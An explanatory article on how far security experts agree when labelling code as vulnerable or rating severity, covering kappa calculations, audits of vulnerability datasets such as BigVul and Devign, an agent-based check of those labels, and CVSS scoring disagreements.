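# How consistent security experts are as a training signal for code models

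## What security experts are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

Code models are language models that write, repair or review programs. The code they write is often insecure, so developers train them on examples of safe and unsafe programs and test them on code that someone has already judged safe or unsafe. Security professionals make some of these judgments. They read a piece of code and say whether an attacker could abuse it, how bad that would be, how hard the attack would be, or which of two programs is safer.

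Security experts can disagree widely about the same code. In a 2026 study, two experienced engineers read the same 50 programs, and one called 30 of them secure while the other called 17 secure. A model trained on conflicting labels could learn one person's habits or an average of both. Which it learns depends on how often the experts disagree, and probably even more on how they disagree. Researchers have published little about models trained on security experts' labels, so some of what follows relies on theory and on studies of other kinds of rater.

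### Four judgements about one flaw

A program that opens image files might start by reading a header that gives the length, in bytes, of the caption that follows. It sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in as many bytes as the header specifies without checking that they fit. If an attacker writes 4,000 in the header, the program overwrites whatever is next to the caption in memory. This is called a buffer overflow. An ordinary file doesn't trigger it, a careless attack crashes the program, and a skilled attack may make the program run the attacker's own commands.

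Experts may be asked whether the code has a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property such as secrecy or availability. The missing check looks like one, but a rater who sees only the copying code can't tell. If another part of the program already rejects captions over 256 bytes, or if the program only opens files that it wrote itself, the missing check is sloppy but harmless.

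Severity is how much harm a vulnerability could do if someone exploited it, usually rated as low, medium, high or critical. It depends partly on where the code runs. An image parser that crashes is a nuisance in a photo viewer on one laptop, but more serious on a server that makes thumbnails of strangers' uploads. Many raters use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to fixed questions into a score from 0 to 10.

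Exploitability is whether, and how easily, someone can turn a flaw into a working attack. Operating systems now randomize the layout of memory, and compilers can put guard values next to buffers, so an attacker may need a second flaw to exploit a buffer overflow. A working attack proves that a flaw is exploitable, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it isn't, since a better attacker might succeed. Exploitability is also different from the likelihood that someone will try to attack.

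The last judgement is which of two versions of the code is safer. Suppose a programmer offers two repairs. One allocates as much memory as the header specifies, which ends the overflow but lets an attacker crash the machine with a file that specifies several gigabytes. The other rejects long captions, but only in one of the two places where the program reads them. The rater has to weigh a crash that is easy to cause against a smaller chance that an attacker takes over the machine. Somebody who runs a hospital system may weigh these risks differently from somebody who guards trade secrets.

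Two experts can agree on one of these judgements and disagree on another. The judgements also differ in how far facts can settle them. Anyone can use an execution check, a test that runs the code to see whether the flaw appears, to find out whether a given file crashes a given version of the program. Severity depends both on facts of that kind and on conventions about which harms matter more. Asking how many labels are wrong therefore makes good sense for "vulnerable" and somewhat less sense for "high" severity.

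### How a label enters training and testing

Comparisons need the least processing before they can be used for training. Two programs written for the same request, with a label marking the better one, form a preference pair. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) uses such pairs to train models to favour the secure program over the insecure one. Yes-or-no labels are usually used to train a reward model, which learns to score answers, and those scores then guide the training of another model. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) started with code snippets marked 1 for vulnerable or 0 for not vulnerable, and trained a reward model to reason about a snippet and predict its mark. A second model then wrote new code, which received a score of two if the reward model classified it as free of the flaw type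 in question, and zero otherwise. Even a snippet on which experts would split evenly enters this process as a 0 or 1.

Those marks seldom come from a panel of experts. As Wu and colleagues explain, datasets of this sort typically draw on saved changes that repaired a security flaw in a real project, and treat the code before the repair as vulnerable and the code after it as patched. The label therefore depends on a project's decision that there was something to fix. Some companies use expert judgement more directly in training. HackerOne's *Scaling Expert Oversight of AI* describes how human experts check the findings of the company's code-review system, and how the company uses their feedback to fine-tune it.

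A label can also serve as the answer key of a benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) inspected suspicious test items by hand and found some with no stable best answer. It argues that such items may still be usable for preference training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test questions because the benchmark treats each label as the truth. However, noise averages out only when the errors fall in both directions. If the raters share a bias, collecting more of their labels only reproduces that bias more precisely.

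### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. Validity is how far ratings match the fact they are meant to capture. Reliability is much easier to study because nobody has to know the right answer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman makes this point in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. He says that when several people judge the same realistic case, measuring how much their judgements vary also measures how much their errors vary.

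Poor reliability limits validity. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman's co-author Olivier Sibony gives the example of two doctors who make different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. With yes-or-no labels, if a right answer exists, every disagreement between two raters contains exactly one wrong label. If two raters label 50 programs and disagree on 17, then at least 17 of their 100 labels are wrong. There may be more, because the raters may also share mistakes, which counting disagreements can't detect.

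Experts can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they all make the same mistake. Suppose the image parser's programmer adds a check that the caption length is below 256, but stores the length as a number that can be negative. A header value of −1 passes the check, and the copying routine then reads the same bits as a very large positive number. Five experts in a hurry might all miss this and mark the version safe.

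Automated tools can also be consistent without being accurate. Static analysers search source code for risky patterns without running it, and a fixed set of rules applied to the same file returns the same verdict every time. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, compared such verdicts with the results of real attacks on web applications written by the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Attacks succeeded against 38.6% of the working applications that the analysers flagged and 41.0% of all working applications, so flagged applications were no more likely to be broken.

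Raters' own confidence is no substitute for either measure. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, asked 18 software developers, not security specialists, to pick the better of two programs, with three developers on each task. On the security pairs none of the developers reported low confidence, and about a fifth reported very high confidence. Yet their notes described security as harder to assess without specialist knowledge, and people did worse than models on the efficiency and security tasks. (The answer key for the security pairs was itself the verdict of static analysers, so a developer who "failed" may now and then have been right.)

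Published datasets can also make their raters look more reliable than they were. A separate part of the same benchmark tests which of two programs developers would rather use. For this part, Liu and colleagues sampled one pair of programs for each of 309 tasks and kept 145 pairs on which the three votes did not conflict, so the published data leaves out the disagreements.

### Cohen's kappa, worked on fifty programs

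The study with the two engineers is the one by Lunghi and colleagues, who needed human labels to check a model that was grading code for them. They took 50 randomly selected programs that language models had written in Python. Two people whom they describe as software engineering experts, with 8 and 7 years of experience, labelled each program as secure or not secure, independently and under one written definition: a program is secure if it contains no vulnerability that somebody can exploit in the context of the task. The paper does not present the two as security specialists. Their labels fall out like this:

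| | Rater B: secure | Rater B: insecure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Rater A: insecure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

They agreed on 15 + 18 = 33 programs, or 66%. That figure flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement between two raters, takes out this chance agreement:

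kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater used each label. Rater A called 60% of the programs secure, and rater B called 34% secure. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would be expected to say "secure" on 0.60 × 0.34 = 20.4% of programs and "insecure" on 0.40 × 0.66 = 26.4%, for a chance agreement of 46.8%. They actually agreed on 66%, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.192 / 0.532, or 0.36. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, so the two engineers' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

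This counts as "fair" agreement on a widely used scale, though the cut-offs on such scales are somewhat arbitrary. The sample is also small, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.11 to 0.61, from nearly useless to fairly good agreement.

The two cells where the raters disagree are more informative than the kappa. In 15 of the 17 disagreements, rater A said "secure" and rater B said "insecure". If the raters were equally strict, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 400 tries.

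Rater A passed 30 programs and rater B passed 17, so they had to disagree on at least 13, however similar their views of which programs were riskier. If those 13 had been the only disagreements, agreement would have been 74% and kappa 0.51, the highest value possible with these totals. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, call this the maximum kappa and recommend reporting it next to the ordinary one. The raters had only four disagreements beyond the unavoidable 13, two in each direction. This suggests that the engineers would have ranked the programs in much the same order of risk, but drew the line between "secure" and "insecure" in different places.

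A reward model trained only on rater A's labels would learn to pass about 60% of programs like these, while one trained only on rater B's would learn to pass about a third. This is an inference from the counts, as nobody trained a reward model on these labels.

The 0.36 figure does not show how reliable security experts are in general. Besides the question of who the raters were, the programs were unusual. They came from a benchmark that included only tasks that led a model to write code that a static analyser flags, so the sample probably contained a lot of code that looks dangerous, whether or not it is. The two engineers might have agreed far more often on ordinary code.

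### Why kappa moves with how common each label is

Two pairs of raters can agree equally often and get very different kappa values. Kowalska and colleagues show this with two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs and decided from the left eye whether each was fit for breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. They agreed on "yes" for 52 dogs and on "no" for only 1, and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the 53 agreements into 27 on "yes" and 26 on "no" and left the 7 disagreements unchanged, agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

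This happens because of the chance term, which is the agreement expected if raters labelled cases without looking at them. When both raters say "yes" to almost everything, chance agreement can be 86%, so observed agreement of 88% is barely an improvement. With balanced labels, chance agreement is only 50%. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that the effect can arise either because one outcome really is very common among the cases or because at least one rater tends to choose it.

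This matters in security because flaws are rare in most code. Raters who review an ordinary project function by function will write "not vulnerable" nearly every time, so their kappa may be low even when their raw agreement is high. Some researchers therefore report Gwet's AC1, a related measure that estimates chance agreement differently and falls much less when one label dominates. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), for example, two authors sorted 100 security advisories (public notices about vulnerabilities) into a standard list of risk categories. Their labels had a kappa of 0.76 and an AC1 of 0.95.

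A low kappa can be a fair warning even when AC1 is high. AC1 on the original table of dogs would be about 0.86, which sounds excellent. Yet of the 8 dogs that got a "no" from at least one specialist, only one got a "no" from both. If the goal is to catch rare bad cases, those 8 dogs are the ones that matter. The same is true of "vulnerable" labels in a code base where most of the code is not vulnerable. Readers need the full table to see this problem, because neither coefficient shows it alone.

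Label imbalance doesn't explain the low agreement on the 50 Python programs, because 47% of all labels there were "secure". AC1 is 0.32, slightly below kappa.

### Kinds of disagreement

The 2021 book *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, has useful terms for describing what the table shows. "Noise" is unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical, and "bias" is their average error. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarises the book's formula for cancer doctors. The mean squared error of a set of judgements equals bias squared plus noise squared. A study of agreement measures only the noise term. The book also divides noise into parts, three of which apply to security labels almost unchanged.

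Level noise is the book's term for a difference in strictness, where some raters consistently call things insecure or severe more readily than others. Suppose one expert scores the image-parser overflow 8 out of 10 and a second flaw, such as a password written to a log file, 6. A milder colleague might score both flaws two points lower, at 6 and 4. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) measures level noise as the spread of the raters' average labels. For the two engineers, those averages are 60% and 34% "secure".

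A rater-by-item difference, which corresponds to pattern noise, depends on which expert judges which flaw. If a colleague scores the overflow 6 and the logged password 8, their average is the same as that of the first expert, who gave 8 and 6. Neither is stricter overall, but they rank the two flaws in opposite order, which their averages don't show. Someone who has spent years on memory errors may see danger in an overflow that a web specialist passes over, and the web specialist may be quicker to see the danger in a leaked password.

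Occasion noise is variation in one rater's judgments over time. An expert might read the same parser in March and again in June, not recognise it, and give a different answer. Kahneman describes this in the interview with McKinsey Quarterly, along with judges whose sentences vary with the temperature outside. To detect it, a study has to show raters the same item twice. Wahid and colleagues class it as part of pattern noise, and in a study where everyone labels everything once, it can't be distinguished from a rater-by-item difference.

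Kejriwal and colleagues found level and pattern noise outside the courtroom, in the human labels behind tests of everyday common sense, which is a far easier subject than memory safety. The noise appeared even among raters working under careful laboratory conditions.

Security work has two more sources of disagreement, which the three-part scheme doesn't separate. One is a lack of context. A rater who sees only the image parser's copying code must guess whether another function checks the caption length, and two raters may guess differently. Showing both raters the rest of the program may resolve the disagreement, but asking more people to guess won't.

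Raters may also be answering different questions. If two engineers are asked whether the parser is "secure", one may consider whether a stranger could attack it in the program as it stands today, and the other whether the code is good enough to reuse in another program. Both can be right. Sibony insists that noise means "unwanted" variation, and it's not obvious that this variation is an error. The fault lies with whoever wrote the question, and a model trained on the mixed answers learns a blend of two standards that neither engineer holds.

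These kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. The one-sided split over the 50 Python programs looks like a difference in strictness, but a difference in how the raters read the question could produce the same split. The definition referred to exploitation "in the context of the task". If rater A took this to mean the inputs that the task describes, and rater B took it to mean anything an attacker might send, rater B would consistently look stricter. Determining which explanation is right would require the raters' reasons, which the labels don't include.

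## Whether a piece of code is vulnerable

Most of the "vulnerable" labels that models learn from come from security fixes, and dataset builders usually assign them one function at a time (a function is a named block of code that other parts of a program can call). If a commit, or saved change, fixed a security flaw, they label the old version of every function it changed as vulnerable and the functions it left alone as not vulnerable. *DiverseVul* (2023) reports that BigVul, one of the most popular datasets, has 11,823 vulnerable functions from 3,754 commits, an average of about three per commit.

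An expert who read the code would often disagree with the label. Suppose the programmer fixes the caption overflow in the image parser by passing the buffer's size to the copying function. Every caller must now pass the size, so the same commit changes nine other functions. All ten are labeled vulnerable, although only one lacked a check. If the commit also cleaned up spacing in other functions, those are labeled vulnerable too.

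A lot of research depends on labels like these. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning and found that 53 used at least one of three datasets: BigVul, Devign and ReVeal.

To build the *Devign* dataset, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2019) used keywords such as "injection" to pick out commits that might concern security. Four professional security researchers then spent 600 hours deciding which of these commits really fixed a vulnerability. They worked in two rounds and cross-checked the results, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. The dataset covers 48,687 such commits, so the experts spent about 44 seconds per commit across both rounds. They judged only commits. When they accepted one as a security fix, the functions it changed were automatically labeled vulnerable.

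### What auditors found when they read the functions

Several teams have since checked samples of these labels by hand. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) took 70 functions marked vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers, each with two to five years of security experience, checked whether the lines that the fix changed were related to the reported flaw. They judged 80% of Devign's labels accurate, 54% of BigVul's, and 29% of D2A's, which come from a static analyser's warnings. They found no errors in the sample from the fourth dataset, Juliet, which consists of artificial programs written to contain known flaws.

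Risse and colleagues used a stricter test. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions marked vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. For each function, they read the fix and any public report of the flaw, and judged whether that function was the source of the flaw. They concluded that it was for 39 functions in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul.

A third team, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), got an even lower figure for Devign. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, three people voted on 50 Devign functions and judged only 24% of them to be vulnerable.

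| Share of "vulnerable" labels judged correct | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Other audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% (Ding and colleagues) |
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% (*DiverseVul*) |
| DiverseVul | – | 65% | 60% (*DiverseVul*) |

The three figures for Devign are too far apart to be explained by sampling error, which is about ten points either way. Some of the gap comes from different rules. Croft and colleagues weren't sure whether a function that calls vulnerable code should itself count as vulnerable, and they tentatively accepted ambiguous cases as correct. Risse and colleagues rejected such callers, as did Ding and colleagues, who also rejected any function whose flaw arises only from several functions working together. Those functions make up another 18% of Ding and colleagues' Devign sample. Croft and colleagues say they checked only functions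 marked vulnerable, so Risse and colleagues seem to be wrong when they suggest that the figures also differ because Croft and colleagues included functions marked safe in theirs.

The teams also disagreed about whether a change had anything to do with security, which should be easier to settle. Croft and colleagues attributed 11 of their 70 Devign functions (16%) to commits that fixed no vulnerability or to irrelevant edits. Risse and colleagues put the figure at 31 of 100, and Ding and colleagues put it at 58%. The teams' categories don't match exactly, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Ding and colleagues suspect that keywords misled Devign's original experts. One commit those experts accepted as a security fix removed code that checked for memory leaks.

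Labels can be made more accurate without more expert reading. Ding and colleagues built a dataset, PrimeVul, that labels a function vulnerable if it meets either of two narrow rules. Under the first, the function must be the only one that the fix changed. The second uses the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where analysts describe publicly known flaws. The NVD description must name the function, or name its file when the fix changed nothing else in that file. The team checked 50 functions from each rule and found that 86% of the labels were correct under the first and 92% under the second. However, the rules discard every fix that meets neither condition.

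### How far the auditors agree with one another

Each audit uses its own verdicts as the ground truth, so the auditors' consistency matters a lot. The two raters in Croft and colleagues' audit had a kappa of 0.63. The two in Risse and colleagues' audit agreed on 82% of functions, for a kappa of 0.64. Both pairs then discussed their disagreements and settled on one label.

The better test is whether two separate teams agree. Croft and colleagues read 70 BigVul functions, all of which are among the 100 that Risse and colleagues read. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, compared the two sets of verdicts and found agreement on 54 of the 70 functions, with a kappa of 0.55.

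The published percentages imply that Croft and colleagues accepted 38 of the 70 labels and Risse and colleagues accepted 26. Both teams accepted 24 of the same labels and rejected 30 of the same labels. Of the 16 disagreements, 14 are functions that only Croft and colleagues accepted, and 2 are functions that only Risse and colleagues accepted. If the teams were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 240 times. The two engineers who read 50 Python programs also disagreed mostly in one direction, but the uneven split between these two teams is probably because Croft and colleagues gave ambiguous labels the benefit of the doubt.

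Agreement between the two teams was, if anything, slightly lower than agreement between individuals within a team, even though each team had already discussed and agreed on its labels. Discussion should catch individual mistakes and so make the teams' labels match more often. The samples are too small to make much of the difference, but the result fits the idea that each team had its own labelling rules, which discussion within the team would only reinforce.

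Raters can also agree for poor reasons. Farhad and Dass (2026), in *LLMVul*, collected C and C++ functions that AI coding tools had helped to write, and independently judged 100 that automated tools had flagged. Their kappa was 0.79, higher than in any of these audits. But they worked only from the function's text and the type of weakness the tools suspected. Two people who read the same 30 lines with the same suspicion in mind will probably notice the same risky operation, and neither can see a check in another file that might have changed one rater's mind.

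### A function that is safe only if its callers are careful

Risse and colleagues give an example from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on phones and other small devices. One of its functions divides a block of data into equal parts and takes the number of parts from the function that calls it. If that number is zero, the program divides by zero and crashes. The function doesn't check for zero, but perhaps every caller does.

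Suppose two experts see only this function. One says it is vulnerable because nothing in it stops a zero. The other says it is not vulnerable because in this sort of code the caller is supposed to check. Both have read the function correctly but made different guesses about code they can't see. If a dataset records the first answer as correct because someone later found a caller that doesn't check, the second expert's "error" is mostly bad luck.

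Both experts could instead be given the whole program. If an outsider can supply a file that leads to a zero, the program is vulnerable, and an expert who says otherwise is wrong. This flaw received a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. If every caller checks for zero, nobody can exploit the flaw in the program as it stands. One expert may still flag the function in case someone later adds a caller that doesn't check, but the experts then disagree about what the label means.

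Experts may agree that a program is open to attack but disagree about which of two functions to blame, because a check in either would fix it. Risse and colleagues always blamed the function that receives the bad value. That convention is sensible, but another team could blame the function that passes the value, and would then label the same findings differently.

Whether a function is vulnerable usually depends on code outside it. Risse and colleagues called 151 functions vulnerable, and judged that none of them could be recognised as vulnerable from its own text. In nearly all cases the missing information was what another function does or what values the callers pass in. They also took 90 functions marked safe and tried to imagine a surrounding program in which each would be dangerous, and they succeeded for 82.

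But "None" reflects a strict standard that very few functions could meet, because almost any function that accepts data from elsewhere is harmless if the data are always harmless. An experienced reader who sees a copy without a length check can't be certain that it's exploitable but may have good reason to think it likely, and a yes-or-no label can't record that judgment.

The two researchers agreed on 98% of these judgements about context. They also report a kappa of 0.96, but that value requires chance agreement to be 50%. Nearly every label here was the same, which makes chance agreement much higher, so the raw percentage is more useful.

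Missing context explains many of the problems with labels that people or models assign to isolated functions. It doesn't explain much of the disagreement between the two audit teams, because both could see the fix and the surrounding code. Their remaining disagreements were more about rules, and some were presumably mistakes.

### Testing the labels by attacking the code

Zhang and Chen tried to avoid relying on opinion by running the code. They had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0, attack all 35,849 functions marked vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. This took about 20 minutes per function and cost $60,000 in total.

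For each function, the agent rebuilds the project as it was just before the fix and reads the fix to work out what the flaw might be. Then it writes an input that should trigger the flaw. If nothing happens, it checks how far the input got and tries again. If the input triggers a fault, the agent runs it on the repaired version to see whether the fault goes away. It also has to show that the labelled function caused the fault, because a crash may start in one function and surface in another.

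One of their cases is a fix to zstd, a compression library. The commit changed four functions, and BigVul marks all four as vulnerable. The agent found an input that made one of them write a byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the repaired version returned an error. The commit only added debugging messages to the other three, and running their changed lines caused no fault. The public description wrongly called the flaw a race condition, in which operations interfere because of their timing, but the fault the agent triggered came from a missing size check.

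| Outcome | BigVul | DiverseVul | PrimeVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 55.7% | 92.2% | 57.2% |
| Corrected to "not vulnerable" | 43.4% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 19.0% |
| Attacked but undecided | 13.6% | 32.3% | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| No usable test | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Functions | 10,900 | 18,945 | 6,004 | 35,849 |

The confirmed shares are close to those found in manual audits, which were 39% for BigVul in Risse and colleagues' sample and 86% and 92% for PrimeVul in its creators' check.

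The undecided group is large because failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove that the code is safe. The agent may have tried the wrong inputs, never reached the dangerous line, or watched for the wrong symptom. Zhang and Chen therefore allow a correction only after seven checks. These include confirming that the disputed line ran and that the monitoring tool could detect the suspected kind of fault. The agent must also find a reason in the source code why the attack failed, such as an existing check that handles the bad input. Even then, the correction covers only the suspected flaw under the conditions tested.

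They give the example of a 23-line extract in BigVul, taken from a 129-line function. The extract runs cleanly because the dataset left out the part of the function that contains the dangerous operation.

The undecided cases also leave the label error rate, the share of labels that are wrong, uncertain. For DiverseVul it could be anywhere from 11% to 44%, depending on how many of the undecided and untested functions are mislabeled, and assuming the agent got all the others right.

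"Confirmed" is also a slightly weaker claim than "vulnerable". It means that the agent demonstrated a real defect in the function, but not that an attacker could reach the function. When the whole project wouldn't run, the agent tested the function on its own with the relevant surrounding code, so a strict expert might accept the evidence and still reject the label.

To check the agent, Zhang and Chen each reviewed a random sample of 581 decisions without being told what the agent had decided, and then agreed on a verdict. They supported 545 of the decisions, contradicted 12, and found too little evidence for 24. Depending on the dataset, they supported 90% to 92% of confirmations and 93% to 99% of corrections. These rates are high, but the reviewers had helped to write the criteria, and they worked from files that the agent had assembled. When those files include a crash log, it partly reveals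 the answer.

The comparison with earlier human labels is a harder test, and the agent did less well on it:

| Comparison | Functions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and Risse and colleagues, BigVul | 92 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Agent and Risse and colleagues, DiverseVul | 87 | 78% | 0.50 |
| Agent and Croft and colleagues, BigVul | 63 | 68% | 0.36 |
| The two human teams, BigVul | 70 | 77% | 0.55 |

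On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues about as closely as the other human team did. The figures exclude functions the agent couldn't classify, which may slightly inflate its agreement.

In 17 of its 21 disagreements with Risse and colleagues on BigVul, the agent confirmed that a function was vulnerable when they had called it secure. In seven of these cases, they had blamed another function in the same commit. In the other ten, they thought the commit wasn't a security fix. But the agent was asked to find a real defect in the function, whether or not the commit fixed it, so both sides could be right about many of these functions.

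### When a flaw began

A dataset builder may also need to know which commit introduced a flaw, in order to mark the right older versions of the program as vulnerable. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VICBench*, had a person and an AI agent independently name that commit for 100 known vulnerabilities. They named the same one in 71 cases (kappa 0.71). Kappa is almost the same as raw agreement here because, with so many commits to choose from, two raters would rarely match by chance. The person was one of the paper's authors and had nine years of programming experience, so this doesn't measure agreement between security experts. A second person settled the other 29 cases after seeing both answers, and a security engineer with 16 years of experience confirmed a random sample of 11 from the final dataset.

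Lu and colleagues' main example shows how easy it is to misjudge which versions of a program are vulnerable. In 2016 a programmer on pac4j, a Java library that handles logins, wrote code that accepted identity tokens without a valid signature. In 2018 somebody moved that code to a new file. Two existing automated methods traced the flaw back only as far as the move, which would make two years of vulnerable versions look safe. The 2016 date is plainly the better answer, because the flaw already existed then and a rater can find it by searching the older files.

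### What happens to detectors when the labels change

Zhang and Chen also tested five detectors, which are models that read a function and predict whether it is vulnerable. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the vulnerable functions and most of its alarms are right. When they corrected the test labels without changing the detectors, F1 fell for all five, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. CodeT5, a language model for code and the best of the five on BigVul, fell from 0.88 to 0.61 on that dataset. Much of its original score had apparently come from flagging functions that were changed in a repair but were not vulnerable.

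Retraining on the corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset, and CodeT5 recovered to 0.70 on BigVul. But on BigVul, retraining seems to have mainly taught the models to stop flagging the corrected functions, and to have made them miss more real flaws as well. When Zhang and Chen removed the corrected functions from the test, leaving confirmed flaws and functions that BigVul had never marked vulnerable, four of the five retrained detectors did worse than the originals. CodeT5's score fell from 0.82 to 0.78, and the share of real flaws it found fell from 83% to 70%. On DiverseVul, four of the five still did better after retraining. These results all come from single training runs, so small differences may not mean much.

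An earlier experiment by Croft and colleagues also suggests that detectors learn the wrong labels along with the right ones. They trained a detector on each dataset and tested it on the functions that they had checked by hand, all of which the dataset had marked vulnerable. For Devign, about 71% of the functions that the detector flagged were correctly labelled, compared with 80% of the whole sample. The figures were 50% and 54% for BigVul, and 20% and 29% for D2A. Flagged functions were therefore no more likely to be correctly labelled than functions picked at random from the same sample.

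A reward model trained on yes-or-no security labels performs much the same task as these detectors, so it would presumably learn the same patterns, though none of these experiments tested one.

A model may be able to do well on such labels without understanding code. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurred in a function, ignoring word order. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published detector had 0.96. On DiverseVul it reached only 0.11, against 0.48 for the best detector, so how well this shortcut works depends on the dataset.

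In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) found a related problem in newer models. They showed 68 language models pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version. Of these models, 64 gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would have if they had judged each version independently. Across the seven models tested on six sets of pairs, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (0.86) and barely with how often it got both right (0.16). A model can therefore raise its F1 on such a test by flagging more functions, without getting better at telling vulnerable code from repaired code.

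## How severe a vulnerability is: studies of CVSS raters

Running the code can often show whether a flaw exists, but not whether its severity is "high" or "critical". Most raters assign those labels using CVSS, which the nonprofit FIRST (the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams) maintains. FIRST intends a flaw to get the same score no matter who rates it, so CVSS falls short of that goal when raters disagree.

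### Eight questions and a formula

Most of the studies below use CVSS version 3 or its minor revision, 3.1. The rater answers eight questions about a flaw, and each answer except the one on Scope has a numerical weight:

| Question | What the rater decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker has to get | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
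| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker must already have | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file | none 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm spreads beyond what the flawed component is responsible for | unchanged, changed |
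| Confidentiality | How much secret information the attacker can read | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability | How badly the attacker can disrupt the service | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The formula combines the first four answers into a measure of how easy the attack is, and the last three into a measure of harm:

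ease = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

loss = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

harm = 6.42 × loss

The score is ease plus harm, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If there is no loss, the score is 0. A score of 0 counts as "none", 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

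Answering "changed" on Scope raises the weights for low and high privileges to 0.68 and 0.50, changes the harm formula to 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)^15, and multiplies the sum of ease and harm by 1.08.

For example, a Cisco product that administrators manage through a web page has a flaw that allows SQL injection. Somebody who logs in with an administrator's password can insert their own commands into the product's database queries and then read, change or delete data they shouldn't have access to. The NVD's answers are network, low complexity, high privileges, no interaction, Scope unchanged, and high for all three kinds of harm. Ease is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.23, and harm is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. They add up to 7.11, which CVSS rounds up to 7.2 and classes as high severity.

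Raters can agree on seven of the eight questions and still put this flaw in different bands. If a rater thinks the attacker has to be on a neighbouring network, ease drops to 0.90 and the score to 6.8, which is medium. If the rater keeps "network" but decides that Scope has changed, ease rises to 2.29 and harm to 6.05, and the score is 9.1, which is critical.

CVSS uses a fixed formula to turn a rater's eight answers into a score, so raters' scores differ only when their answers do. This doesn't show whether the formula weights the answers sensibly. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) found that its scores differ by 0.13 points on average from the opinion of CVSS's own maintainers, though other experts might weigh the answers differently.

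### What 196 raters made of eight flaws

The most detailed test of CVSS raters is *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024). In the winter of 2020/21, the researchers surveyed 196 active CVSS users, who had used it for about six years on average. They randomly split the participants into groups of 97 and 99, and each person scored four vulnerabilities from short written descriptions.

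The first group scored two flaws in a teaching platform, the Cisco flaw above, and a second Cisco flaw that lets anyone see the server's software version. The second group scored memory errors in Adobe Acrobat and Google Chrome, banking apps that don't check whether they are connected to the real bank, and a router that omits a protective setting on its login cookies.

These were not typical cases. Wunder and colleagues had first asked experienced raters which questions cause arguments, and then picked common types of flaw that raise those questions. Their raw counts, published as *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, show how the scores fell into bands:

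| Flaw | Published score | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Pairs who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | 6.1 (medium) | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 5.4 (medium) | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
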